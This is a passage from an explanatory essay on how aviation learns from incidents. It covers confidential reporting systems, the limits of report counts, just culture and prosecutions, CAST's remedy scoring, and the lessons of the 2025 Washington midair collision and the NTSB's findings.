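The recorder is much less useful for explaining behaviour. It would have shown that the copilot's aircraft was several thousand feet too high, but not that the copilot had got up at 2.30 or had hesitated to press the captain. Airlines therefore need confidential reports as well as recorder data.

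Employers or regulators could also use flight data to punish pilots, so the law protects it. According to the Department of Transportation, the FAA may not use data from an approved Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme for enforcement, except over criminal or deliberate acts. In exchange, airlines must send the FAA combined data for monitoring trends.

The national Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme brings these sources together. An airline that sees a few odd descents near one airport can learn whether other airlines see them too. By April 2016 the programme connected about 185 data sources, and its members included 45 airlines. Its voluntary data came from operators that accounted for 99 percent of US commercial airline operations, according to the FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016). That figure is the operators'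 share of traffic, not the share of incidents the programme captures.

### Why a count of reports is not an accident rate

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and how likely people are to report each one:

reports = events × chance of reporting

Suppose 1,000 events happen in a year and people report 10 percent of them, which gives 100 reports. The next year there are only 800 events, but people report 20 percent, which gives 160. Events fell by 20 percent, so flying became safer by this measure, but reports rose by 60 percent. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that people made fewer errors or that they were more afraid to report them.

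ASRS figures show that the chance of an incident being reported can change greatly. In March 1996, the ASRS received 33 reports from cabin crew, mechanics, the military and all other groups except pilots and controllers, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). In February 2026, it received 2,467 from the same groups, about 75 times as many. The increase is too large to be explained by greater danger in cabins and hangars, and NASA had been trying to persuade cabin crew and mechanics to take part.

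Controllers' share of reports, by contrast, fell. In the first four years they sent in about as many reports as pilots did, but in both March 1996 and February 2026 they supplied only about 3 percent of the total. This drop does not mean that controllers had almost stopped making mistakes.

Rule changes can also affect the count. Since 1979, each pilot who wants the waiver has had to file separately, so one error in a two-pilot cockpit can easily produce two reports. Eisenbraun predicted this effect at the time. NASA's analysts can match such reports, but someone who adds up the monthly intake will count the event twice.

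Flight data can sometimes reveal what share of events pilots report. If an airline's recorders show 1,000 unstable approaches and its pilots reported 100 of them, the reporting rate was 10 percent. This works only for events that a recorder can detect, which excludes most misunderstandings between pilots and controllers.

The people who report and the events they choose to report are also not random samples. Cheaney and Billings found that more than 80 percent of the early ASRS reports described human error. This is not the share of aviation hazards caused by human error, because a pilot who makes a mistake has a legal incentive to report it, while a pilot who notices a worn part may just tell a mechanic.

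Some people file mainly to protect themselves, as Bond complained in 1979. Connell replied that about 42 percent of reports don't involve breaking a rule, so immunity cannot be the reason for filing those. It might still be the reason for the other 58 percent. The FAA acknowledges that some reporters want to reduce their culpability, but thinks this is becoming less common as people gain confidence in the system.

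A selfish report can still be useful. A pilot who files only to keep a licence may reveal that two taxiways have confusing signs. But that pilot has a reason to blame the signs rather than a lapse of attention, and NASA does not check the account, so one self-serving report is weak evidence about who was at fault. Several independent reports about the same signs are much stronger evidence that the signs are a problem.

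The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards. Very few reports can be enough to identify a hazard. In the late 1970s, a pilot flying over mountains near Las Vegas at night followed a controller's directions at 3,500 feet and became worried about the terrain. The pilot had to ask at least three times before learning that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report about the area. It alerted the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas.

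## Which errors just culture protects and which it punishes

Employers and regulators punish mistakes partly to make everyone more careful, but punishment also gives people a reason to hide what went wrong, as the FAA's early reporting programmes showed. Aviation's usual compromise is just culture, under which employers and regulators punish recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest errors.

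In a 1978 case about a pilot's dismissal, the British judge Lord Denning held that in some jobs the consequences of a mistake are so serious that a single failure to meet the required standard justifies dismissal. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, objected that all pilots eventually make errors, so an airline that applied this rule would have to sack every one of them.

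Deterrence works best on people who know they are taking a risk. The hard case is negligence, where someone fails to notice a risk they should have noticed. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), a guide by David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked with airlines, quoted legal arguments for and against punishing it. One is that a threat cannot deter people who do not realise it applies to them. The other is that the threat gives people a reason to pay attention. Marx thought organisations would gain more by learning from negligent employees than by punishing them. He wrote that aviation had greatly reduced harm by letting people report their errors, but he gave no figures.

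He also reprinted two airlines' rules. At an American airline in 1996, employees who reported their own error of judgement within ten minutes still lost five days' pay, and were dismissed after a second mishap. The airline also threatened to dismiss anyone who failed to report a mishap, but an employee whose mistake nobody had seen might still do better by keeping quiet. The other airline promised not to blame people for honest mistakes they reported, and reserved discipline for deliberate damage, recklessness and failure to report.

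### Tests for deciding who is to blame

Reason also opposed a complete amnesty. He argued that employees usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and that they lose respect for a disciplinary system that lets those colleagues carry on. They are also the people a reckless colleague is most likely to hurt. But he estimated from experience that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts deserve no blame.

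His decision tree begins with intention. If someone meant both the act and the harm, it is sabotage or something similar, and probably a matter for the police. The next question is whether the person had taken alcohol or drugs. A medical reason for taking drugs reduces the blame. For example, in 1975 the copilot of a Boeing 747 misheard an altitude while descending towards Nairobi, and the aircraft came within just over 200 feet of the ground before the captain reacted. The copilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised medicine that caused drowsiness.

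If drugs played no part, the next question is whether the person knowingly broke a safety procedure. If so, the verdict depends on whether the procedure was available, clear, correct and possible to follow. A mechanic who ignores a good instruction may have been reckless, but ignoring an unworkable one reveals a fault in the instruction.

For everything else, Reason recommended a "substitution test" that he credited to Neil Johnston. The employer imagines someone with similar qualifications and experience in the same situation, knowing only what the person who erred knew at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, the error is blameless. If not, the employer should look for faults in the person's training or selection before considering negligence. Someone who makes many slips may need more training or a different job, but that history does not make the latest slip more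 blameworthy. Traficom, Finland's transport agency, offers a version of the tree in its *Decision making chart*.

Marx used four overlapping labels in 2001: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation of a rule. By the time of an interview with an American patient-safety website, PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he had settled on three categories, each with its own response:

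- Human error is inadvertent, like drifting above the speed limit without noticing. The organisation should redesign the work so that the error is less likely or does less damage.
- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut that the person believes is safe or justified. It calls for coaching, and for removing whatever makes the shortcut attractive.
- Recklessness is a choice to put other people in danger, as a drunk driver does. It calls for punishment.

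### One missed checklist, seven verdicts

Reason described a fictional incident in which a copilot is sorting out load figures with the airline by radio while the aircraft taxis at a busy airport. The copilot is overloaded, does not feel able to tell the captain, and forgets the checks before take-off. As the crew apply power, a horn warns them that the flaps, the wing panels that provide extra lift at low speed, are not set. The crew abandon the take-off, and nobody is hurt. Small changes to this story lead to different judgments about blame.

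| Facts | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most copilots would have forgotten the checks under the same workload | Blameless error | Send load figures earlier, and have crews restart a checklist after an interruption |
| Most would have remembered, but the airline had trained this copilot badly | Error caused by the system | Correct the training |
| Most would have remembered, and the training was good | Possible negligence | Judge the case individually |
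| The crew skipped the checks because the procedure left no time for them | Violation caused by the system | Rewrite the procedure |
| The crew did the checks from memory, as many crews there do, and thought it safe | At-risk behaviour, or possible recklessness | Coach the crew and find out why the habit spread |
| The captain knew that nobody had checked the flaps and took off anyway to avoid a delay | Recklessness | Punish the captain |
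| The copilot had been drinking | Substance abuse | Punish the copilot severely |

The two methods may disagree about the crew who relied on memory. Reason's tree requires an investigator to at least consider recklessness, because the crew knowingly broke a workable procedure. Marx mainly asks whether they knew how much danger they were creating. This disagreement affects a large share of cases. One American airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy. Most came from habits that had spread through the workforce without anyone realising how dangerous they were. If an airline punishes every knowing violation, its staff will report that they followed the procedure, and the airline will not learn that the habit exists. The waiver for pilots who report to the ASRS has the same weakness, because it excludes deliberate violations.

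None of the verdicts depends on whether the warning horn sounded. In 2008 a Spanair crew at Madrid also tried to take off without setting the flaps, but the warning did not sound, and 154 people died. By either method, the deaths should not change the judgement of the crew's behaviour, though in practice they usually do. Marx described a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors, including 5 if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. More than 55 points could lead to dismissal. A careful nurse could therefore lose the job after one fatal mistake, even though a drunk nurse whose patient was unharmed could keep it.

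### How the norm became law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, which has applied since November 2015, is the most detailed legal version of just culture. It requires pilots, controllers, engineers and other staff to report significant hazards within 72 hours. In return, employers may not penalise them over what they report, and authorities may not use the reports against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The same protections cover other people mentioned in a report, such as a captain whose copilot files one.

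People lose this protection if they commit wilful misconduct. They also lose it if they show a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" together with a profound failure of professional responsibility, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An ordinary lapse of attention is much less serious than that.

The employer usually decides first, under internal rules it must write after consulting staff representatives. Each country must also appoint a body to enforce the protections and hear complaints from employees. Prosecutors and judges have the final say on crimes, because the regulation leaves national criminal law in place. Victims can still sue for damages. The regulation requires aviation and judicial authorities to agree in advance on how to handle safety reports, but the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021)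 found that only seven countries had any such arrangement. Few countries had appointed a body to enforce the protections, and the Commission began legal proceedings against several governments. At one workshop, only 4 of 31 industry participants knew of such a body in their country.

The worldwide rules are looser. Under ICAO's *Annex 19*, the civil aviation convention's annex on safety management, countries must protect voluntary reports, but ICAO only recommends the same protection for compulsory ones. Each country chooses the authority that decides whether an exception applies. An amendment has applied since 26 November 2026, but the summary in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) mentions no change to these protections.

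ICAO also allows authorities to stop someone from flying until a safety risk is resolved. It does not classify this as punishment in its safety management manual, on the website Uniting Aviation. This makes sense if a pilot needs retraining, but a pilot who expects to be grounded after an honest report may still not file it.

The *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Philosophy* (2015) changed how the US regulator treats violations, including those its own inspectors discover. The FAA can respond to an unintentional violation with a "compliance action", such as retraining or a corrected procedure, instead of a penalty. *Order 8000.373C* (2022) lists simple mistakes, flawed procedures, lack of understanding and diminished skills as suitable cases. People who repeat a violation may face enforcement, and those who refuse to correct the problem should expect it. In its *Compliance Program*,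 the agency promises "zero tolerance" for intentional or reckless behaviour.

Under this policy, FAA offices choose how to respond to a violation, except where the law requires enforcement. The ASRS waiver instead has fixed conditions that a pilot can check before filing a report. The policy covers more situations, though, because the pilot does not have to report the violation first.

### When prosecutors disagree

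None of these rules prevents a criminal trial. On 8 October 2001, a Scandinavian Airlines jet taking off in fog from Linate airport in Milan hit a business jet that had strayed onto the runway, killing 118 people. The business jet's crew had taken the wrong taxiway, but Italian investigators also found poor signs and markings, and the airport had no working ground radar. In 2004 a court convicted the ground controller and three senior officials responsible for the airport or air traffic control, and sentenced the controller to eight years in prison. Higher courts later changed some of the verdicts and sentences.

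The substitution test might have cleared the controller, since another controller in the same fog without radar could easily have lost track of the aircraft. But the court applied Italian law, which makes it a crime to cause such a disaster through negligence, whether or not the person knew of the danger.

On 29 September 2006 a business jet and a Gol Airlines Boeing 737 collided at 37,000 feet over Brazil. The business jet landed, but all 154 people on the 737 died. Controllers had left the two aircraft at the same altitude, and the business jet's transponder, which should have made it visible to the other aircraft's collision-warning system, was not transmitting. Brazilian investigators criticised both the controllers and the business jet's American pilots, while the NTSB put more emphasis on air traffic control. Brazil kept the pilots in the country for about two months. A court convicted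 them in 2011, and courts also convicted controllers.

Investigators needed candid accounts from people who were also defending themselves against criminal charges. Trials may also discourage people who had nothing to do with the accident from reporting their own mistakes, but the evidence for this is limited. The most often quoted figure comes from the Netherlands, where prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision on a runway at Schiphol. Dutch controllers reportedly filed about half as many incident reports afterwards. Dangerous events are unlikely to have halved so suddenly, so fear is a plausible explanation, but the figure comes from one organisation and there was no comparison group.

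Two other examples suggest that reports increase when employers and governments offer protection. British Airways promised to discipline crews over a reported incident only if they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. Reason noted that its pilots' reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. But the reporting system was new in 1990, so some of the increase probably came from pilots getting used to it. In the European Union, reports rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, faster than the European Commission would have expected from the growth in traffic. The EU regulation that protects reporters also widened the duty to report, so the protections cannot explain the whole increase.

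### Who should draw the line

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker thinks these tests distract from the more important question of who gets to apply them. In *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures*, a chapter of his book *Just Culture*, he acknowledges that people want a clear line because without one it can seem that "anything goes", which is bad for morale and leaves the public unprotected. But he argues that negligence and recklessness are labels that somebody with authority gives an action, usually after learning how badly it ended, rather than properties an investigator can simply find in it.

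The wording of the European regulation supports him, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a risk was "obvious" or a failure "profound". An airline manager may also have an interest in the answer. If a tired copilot misses a checklist item, the manager who approved the work schedule looks better if the company blames the copilot. Reason suggested leaving some judgements to a "jury" of the person's peers, which reduces this conflict of interest, but colleagues who take the same shortcut may be too forgiving. In his interview with PSNet, Marx said local culture ultimately determines what counts as reckless, so two airlines could reach different verdicts on the same act.

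Dekker prefers a restorative approach, in which the organisation asks who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it, rather than which rule someone broke and what penalty they deserve. After a serious error, a controller might explain to the victims what happened and help to redesign the procedure, while the employer supports both. Dekker regards this as a demanding form of accountability, because the controller has to face the people who suffered and help to repair the damage.

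Critics reply that victims are owed more than an explanation. The families of people who die in a crash never agreed to give up a prosecution in exchange for better incident reports, and they may not trust a process that the airline runs. If investigators following a "no blame" policy attribute an accident to "the system", the managers who designed and funded that system may escape responsibility along with the controller. In the Linate case, a criminal court held senior officials responsible, which an internal review reporting to those officials would have been much less likely to do.

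Marx proposed separating compensation from punishment. He gave the example of New Zealand, where a public scheme compensates patients for medical injuries and the criminal law deals with reckless doctors. A similar scheme for air crashes could pay families without proof of fault. It would not satisfy people who want a court to decide publicly who was responsible.

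## How findings become safety changes, and where that step fails

An investigator or a reporting system can identify a hazard, but somebody else usually has to remove it. If part of an aircraft is dangerous, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders the owners of every aircraft of that type to inspect, repair or replace the part by a deadline. Flying the aircraft without complying is illegal. In 2002, the FAA issued a directive ordering the replacement of the Boeing 737's rudder control system.

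FAA staff calculate the risk from a suspected fault to decide whether it makes an airliner unsafe and which correction to require, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022). The correction they choose may still be too weak, as it was between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

If a hazard affects many types of aircraft, the FAA can write a new rule for all airlines. This often takes years, because the agency has to publish a proposal, consider comments and weigh the costs. Changes to training and checklists are usually quicker, and the FAA can change its own air traffic procedures. Airlines and manufacturers can also act without waiting for a rule.

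Ground-proximity warning spread through several of these routes. After the TWA crash near Dulles in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warned pilots when they were dangerously close to the ground. Early versions measured only the height directly below the aircraft, so they gave little notice of a steep mountain ahead. Terrain awareness and warning systems followed in the 1990s. They compare the aircraft's position with a stored map, so they can warn of terrain ahead. The FAA made them compulsory on US airliners by 2005, and airlines wrote procedures for responding to the warnings and trained their crews to follow them.

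The Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that, as of early 2009, no aircraft with a working newer kind of terrain warning system had ever flown into terrain under its pilots' control. In 2010, an Airblue Airbus with such a system hit hills near Islamabad while the system was sounding repeated warnings, to which the captain did not respond properly.

### How the industry chooses its remedies

The US government and airline industry agree on voluntary safety changes mainly through the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). They set it up in 1997, after US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months that killed 841 people. A White House commission had just called for an 80 percent cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. CAST's members include airlines, manufacturers, unions, the FAA, NASA and the military, and it has one chair from industry and one from government. Robert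 Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described its method in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World (2007).

CAST first collected the fatal accidents and aircraft losses of 1987-1996 and assigned each to a single type. It then began with the three types that killed the most people: flying a working aircraft into the ground, crashing during approach or landing, and losing control in flight.

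For each type of accident, a team of specialists then looked for common causes. The team on terrain crashes took ten well-documented investigation reports from several countries and wrote out the sequence of events in each. It marked every point where someone had done something wrong or failed to do something necessary, including some that the original investigators had not explicitly noted. It then proposed remedies for each problem, 106 in all. The approach and landing team proposed 192 remedies, and the loss of control team proposed 292.

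CAST's analysts gave each past accident a weight for its severity, and estimated how much each remedy would reduce the risk of that accident happening again. In simplified form, the calculation is:

risk removed = share of total risk × effectiveness × adoption

Suppose terrain crashes account for 20 percent of the total risk, a warning device would prevent half of them, and the aircraft that carry it make 80 percent of flights. The device would remove 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.08, or 8 percent of the total risk. A remedy that prevents 90 percent of a very rare kind of crash would remove much less.

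Analysts cannot add up the scores of remedies that prevent the same crashes. In this example, 12 of the 20 percentage points of terrain risk remain after the first remedy. If a second remedy with the same effectiveness and adoption works independently of the first, it removes 40 percent of those 12 points, or 4.8. Together the two remove 12.8 percent of the total risk rather than 16. The result is also less precise than it looks, because the effectiveness figure is an expert judgement about how crashes would have gone with the remedy in place.

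A second team assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, could be funded, would work in daily operations and could be ready in time. It also considered whether the change would need a long rulemaking process and whether the public would accept it. By the end, the 298 proposals on terrain and landing had become 13 projects, each with a plan for who would do what, by when and at what cost. CAST calls such changes safety enhancements.

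CAST then adopts enhancements by consensus. It cannot order anyone to act, but its members send senior officials who can commit their organisations, and it expects every member to support agreed decisions. Members may not pass on sensitive data without the owner's permission. In practice, airlines are not entirely free to ignore CAST's work, because FAA inspectors check whether they have considered the risks it identifies and may watch an airline more closely if it has not.

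A group that decides by consensus tends to choose remedies its members can afford. Duke (2003), in the pilots' union magazine article *Safer Skies Position Report*, reported that loss of control had caused 374 of the 390 deaths in US airline accidents over the previous five years. The highest-rated remedies included flight controls that stop an aircraft from exceeding safe limits. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) judged these too expensive to fit to existing aircraft, where the accidents were happening, so pilots of those aircraft would have to rely mainly on better training and procedures.

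The last step is to check whether the enhancements work. A permanent CAST team does this and now uses data from ASIAS, the national programme that combines airlines' reports and flight data. For example, ASIAS analysts learned from voluntary reports that terrain warnings sometimes sounded when aircraft were in no danger, and that pilots were starting to take them less seriously. The analysts worked out what was triggering the false alarms. CAST adopted two enhancements to reduce them, and pilots then reported fewer, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

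### What the 83 percent figure measures

According to the same FAA article, the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008. This figure covers the whole decline, whatever caused it, and the FAA credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities" along with CAST, although people often cite it as CAST's achievement. The FAA published no calculation with the figure. Fatality risk is not a count of accidents or deaths, so neither necessarily fell by 83 percent.

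CAST's own figure of 73 percent is a modelled estimate of how much risk its safety enhancements should remove, based on scoring them against past accidents. Matthews gave it as the reduction achieved by the end of the government's 2007 financial year, but Duke had reported the same figure four years earlier as a prediction of what 48 enhancements would achieve once they were complete. A fall in actual deaths cannot confirm the estimate without some way of separating the effect of CAST's work from everything else that changed.

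The financial estimates depend on the same model. CAST estimated that its plan would cost $540 million over 13 years. It expected the plan to reduce the average cost of accidents from $90 per flight to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. Even if the model overstated the benefit several times over, the plan would still have saved more than it cost.

A more serious weakness of ranking hazards by past deaths is that it gives little or no weight to types of crash that have not happened recently. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) ranks 65 US airline accidents, together equivalent to the loss of 13.9 full aircraft. Its 14 accident types do not include midair collision. The team had studied midair collisions earlier, and for years it had been moving towards using incident data to find hazards before they killed anyone. But that only works if somebody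 looks at the right data and responds to it.

### The collision near Washington

At 8.48 p.m. on 29 January 2025, PSA Airlines flight 5342, a jet arriving from Wichita, collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter about half a mile from Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

The helicopter's pilot was taking an annual flying test with night-vision goggles, accompanied by an instructor. They were following Route 4, a charted helicopter path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The jet's crew had planned to land on runway 1, but the controller asked them to circle to runway 33, where the approach crosses the river above Route 4. A helicopter flying at 200 feet over the eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach, and less if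 it strayed towards the middle of the river.

About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor radio reception cut out the word "circling". The instructor replied that he had the jet in sight and asked for "visual separation", which would make the helicopter crew responsible for keeping clear of it. It was dark, and the two aircraft were about 6.5 nautical miles apart. The jet was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south, and the instructor was probably looking at another one that was heading for runway 1, as most of them were.

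An alarm in the control tower then warned of a conflict. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. While the controller was speaking, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked most of the instruction. The instructor again said he could see the jet.

The jet's collision-avoidance system called out "Traffic, traffic" about 19 seconds before impact. PSA trained its pilots to respond to this alert by looking for the other aircraft, but not to change course because of the alert alone. The system also has a stronger alert, an instruction to climb or descend, which PSA's pilots had to follow even if it contradicted a controller. But the system suppresses that alert close to the ground to avoid false alarms during landing, and the jet was already too low to receive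 it. Its pilots pulled up about one second before the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

The helicopter crew probably believed they were below 200 feet, but their altimeter had probably been reading about 100 feet too low. In this type of helicopter, errors that the Army and the manufacturer regarded as acceptable could add up. Shortly before the collision, one controller was handling 12 aircraft, both helicopters and aeroplanes, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work between two people.

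### What people knew beforehand

In March 2025 the NTSB reported that aeroplanes and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024, or about 390 times a month. In 85 of these events they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Many of the others may have been safe, since pilots near an airport often pass within a mile of one another while watching the other aircraft. But the total shows how heavily the airport depended on pilots seeing each other.

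*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Jennifer Homendy's testimony to Congress as the board's chairwoman, describes how people handled such information. Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters in the area from February 2020 to October 2024. The number of serious events is also 85, but only by coincidence. An FAA computer system for detecting risky events flagged 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Its reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near midair collision.

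Other data showed that helicopters exceeded the maximum altitude on 260 of 523 flights along the part of Route 4 near the collision. With so many flights above the limit, the limit itself was probably at fault, but neither the FAA nor the Army was tracking how often flights exceeded it.

Controllers at the airport had known about the danger for years. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a working group of controllers proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled getting no explanation from senior management for why it wasn't adopted. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its charting rules used that term only for places on the ground.

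In 2023 the regional control centre asked for fewer arrivals per hour, which would have reduced the need to send jets to runway 33. The centre's manager told investigators that the request did not go to higher levels because it was "too political".

An FAA order required regional directors to review helicopter routes every year. The FAA could not produce documents showing that anyone had reviewed the Washington routes. A proper review might well have revealed that Route 4 passed only 75 feet below an approach path.

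The FAA therefore had plenty of warning, but rarely a duty to act on it. When a controller proposed moving Route 4, nobody had to decide by a certain date or explain a refusal. By contrast, the FAA must at least answer a formal NTSB recommendation within ninety days. The two alerts in the jet's cockpit differed in a similar way. "Traffic, traffic" required the pilots to look around if they had time, while the stronger alert would have required them to climb or descend at once.

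Making someone responsible in a rule was not enough either. The regional directors had a clear duty to review the routes, but apparently nobody noticed or objected when the records of those reviews were missing. Such a duty needs a deadline and someone outside the office to check that the work is done.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB gave the probable cause in January 2026. It blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway approach, not regularly reviewing routes and data, and not acting on recommendations to reduce collision risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

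The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* also lists more immediate causes. The helicopter crew did not keep clear of the jet, the tower team lost track of the situation under a heavy workload, and the Army had not made sure its pilots knew about the altimeter errors. Contributing factors included the number of arrivals, the limits of the alerting systems, and the FAA's failure to carry out earlier NTSB recommendations.

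The findings on data access differ for each organisation. The Army did not belong to ASIAS or monitor flight data from its helicopters, and the brigade's pilots had filed no reports of near midair collisions. PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its pilots' reports, but could not see the FAA's radar-based records of close encounters. More data might have alerted both the Army and PSA to the risk. The FAA's air traffic organisation already had most of the evidence and still missed the risk, so it failed mainly in analysis and response.

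Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alerts in airliners. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to tell everyone involved in such an event while the data are still available. It also wanted an objective definition of close encounters and a public database of them, so that airlines and helicopter operators could look for dangerous places themselves.

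The evidence on safety culture is mixed. Controllers at the airport told investigators that they were comfortable reporting concerns, and the controllers' programme received 520 confidential reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. But some FAA staff feared retaliation for raising safety problems. One specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final, and described harassment for objecting to unsafe practices. The NTSB concluded that the air traffic organisation's managers had not supported open communication or just culture. The large number of reports suggests that management's response to them was the weakest point.

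The board made 50 recommendations in its final report, 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The board asked the FAA to separate helicopter routes vertically from approach paths, ensure that annual reviews take place, and give controllers better training and alerts. It asked the Army to start monitoring flight data and find out why its pilots rarely filed reports. It also called for an independent panel to examine the safety culture of the FAA's air traffic organisation.

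The most disputed recommendation concerns ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions. Most aircraft in busy US airspace must have ADS-B Out, which sends the broadcast, but are not required to have ADS-B In, which receives other aircraft's positions and can warn the pilots. In an NTSB simulation, an ADS-B In system first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and gave the helicopter's direction and distance. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have shown the jet, but they were probably too busy to look at them and could not have heard an alert through their helmets. The recommendation therefore specifies a cockpit display with an audible alert.

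The NTSB had already recommended wider use of ADS-B In after a 2019 collision between sightseeing aircraft in Alaska. In November 2024, two months before the later collision, the FAA replied that it considered the existing requirements adequate and did not plan to add any.

### What had changed by late 2026

The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the collision. On 11 March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing part of Route 4 whenever aircraft were landing on runway 33 or taking off from the same strip in the opposite direction. Three days later the FAA removed that part of the route from its charts, which the NTSB said went further than it had asked. The FAA also reduced hourly arrivals and began limited use of a system that spaces them more evenly. Controllers had trained on that system years earlier, but the FAA had never switched it on there.

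Broader changes have been harder to secure. In September 2026 the NTSB rated the FAA's responses to 11 of the 33 recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, although one of its officials had supported doing so at the NTSB's hearing the year before.

Congress may settle the matter. Negotiators from four House and Senate committees announced a final agreement on the ROTOR Act on 7 December 2026, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the bill would require ADS-B In by 2031 and includes military aviation reforms and helicopter route reviews. Civilian and military aircraft in crowded airspace would need equipment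 that helps pilots locate other aircraft nearby. Congress had yet to vote on the agreed text, according to AP's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). If the bill passes, the equipment deadline will fall about six years after the collision.

### Safety management systems

Aviation's intended remedy for unheeded warnings is the safety management system (SMS), a set of procedures that an organisation must follow to find and control its own hazards. It has four parts:

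- Safety policy sets goals and says who is responsible for what.
- Risk management identifies hazards, estimates how dangerous they are and chooses controls.
- Safety assurance checks whether those controls work.
- Safety promotion covers training and communication, so that staff know the system and use it.

The FAA gives the example of an airliner whose tail hits the runway during take-off. The crew stop safely, and the airline finds that the passengers were probably sitting too far back. It examines how staff seat passengers and calculate the aircraft's balance, then has the cabin crew count passengers before departure. The airline must also check whether the count works, and FAA inspectors assess the new process. Without a safety management system (SMS), the airline might have repaired the tail and told the crew to be more careful.

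In 2015 the FAA ordered scheduled US airlines to have a safety management system (SMS) by March 2018, and all 70 met the deadline. The rules are meant to ensure that someone is always responsible for a hazard. Each airline must name an executive who is accountable for safety and let employees report concerns confidentially. An airline that finds a hazard it cannot remove must notify anyone who could help remove it.

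All three organisations in the Washington collision had a safety management system or had started one. PSA's could not detect a risk that was visible mainly in data the airline did not have. The Army's was at an early stage, and until shortly before the accident the brigade's one full-time safety manager covered five battalions and could spend only half his time on flight safety. The FAA's air traffic organisation had a well-documented system, but the documents did not ensure that managers used them to make decisions, and the organisation did not connect the controllers' proposals, the close encounters and the missing route reviews.

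On 27 January 2026, the day the NTSB voted on its findings, the FAA announced the largest reorganisation in its history. A new safety office will run one safety management system (SMS) for the whole agency instead of several separate ones, according to the FAA (2026). This could help bring scattered warnings together, but it could also put more distance between decision-makers and the controllers who know a particular airport, unless the new office has to respond to those controllers.

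Outside enforcement is harder to arrange. The FAA can ground an airline that refuses to control a serious hazard, but it also runs air traffic control, and the office that has overseen air traffic control since 2004 is part of the FAA. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to audit how the air traffic organisation manages safety and to publish the results. The inspector general works outside the FAA but, like the NTSB, can only recommend changes.

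## How much of the fall in deaths the learning system explains

People who want other industries to copy aviation often credit its learning system with most of the fall in deaths. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* addressed to regulators of driverless cars, attributes US airlines' record to a century of companies learning from one another's crashes. In 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million US passengers had fallen by 95 percent in twenty years, and said this was because it had kept improving how it found and responded to risks. Neither source tries to separate the effect of learning from the effects of other changes.

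*Analyzing aviation safety* (Oster, Strong and Zorn, 2013) gives a longer list of causes. Engines and cockpit electronics became more reliable, pilots trained in realistic simulators, and navigation and air traffic management improved. Forecasters learned to recognise wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can force a landing aircraft into the ground. The paper lists accident investigation as "another major contributor", but doesn't estimate how much each cause contributed to the fall in deaths. According to MIT, Barnett also suggests a mixture of technology, training and the work of the FAA and NTSB.

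### The rival explanations

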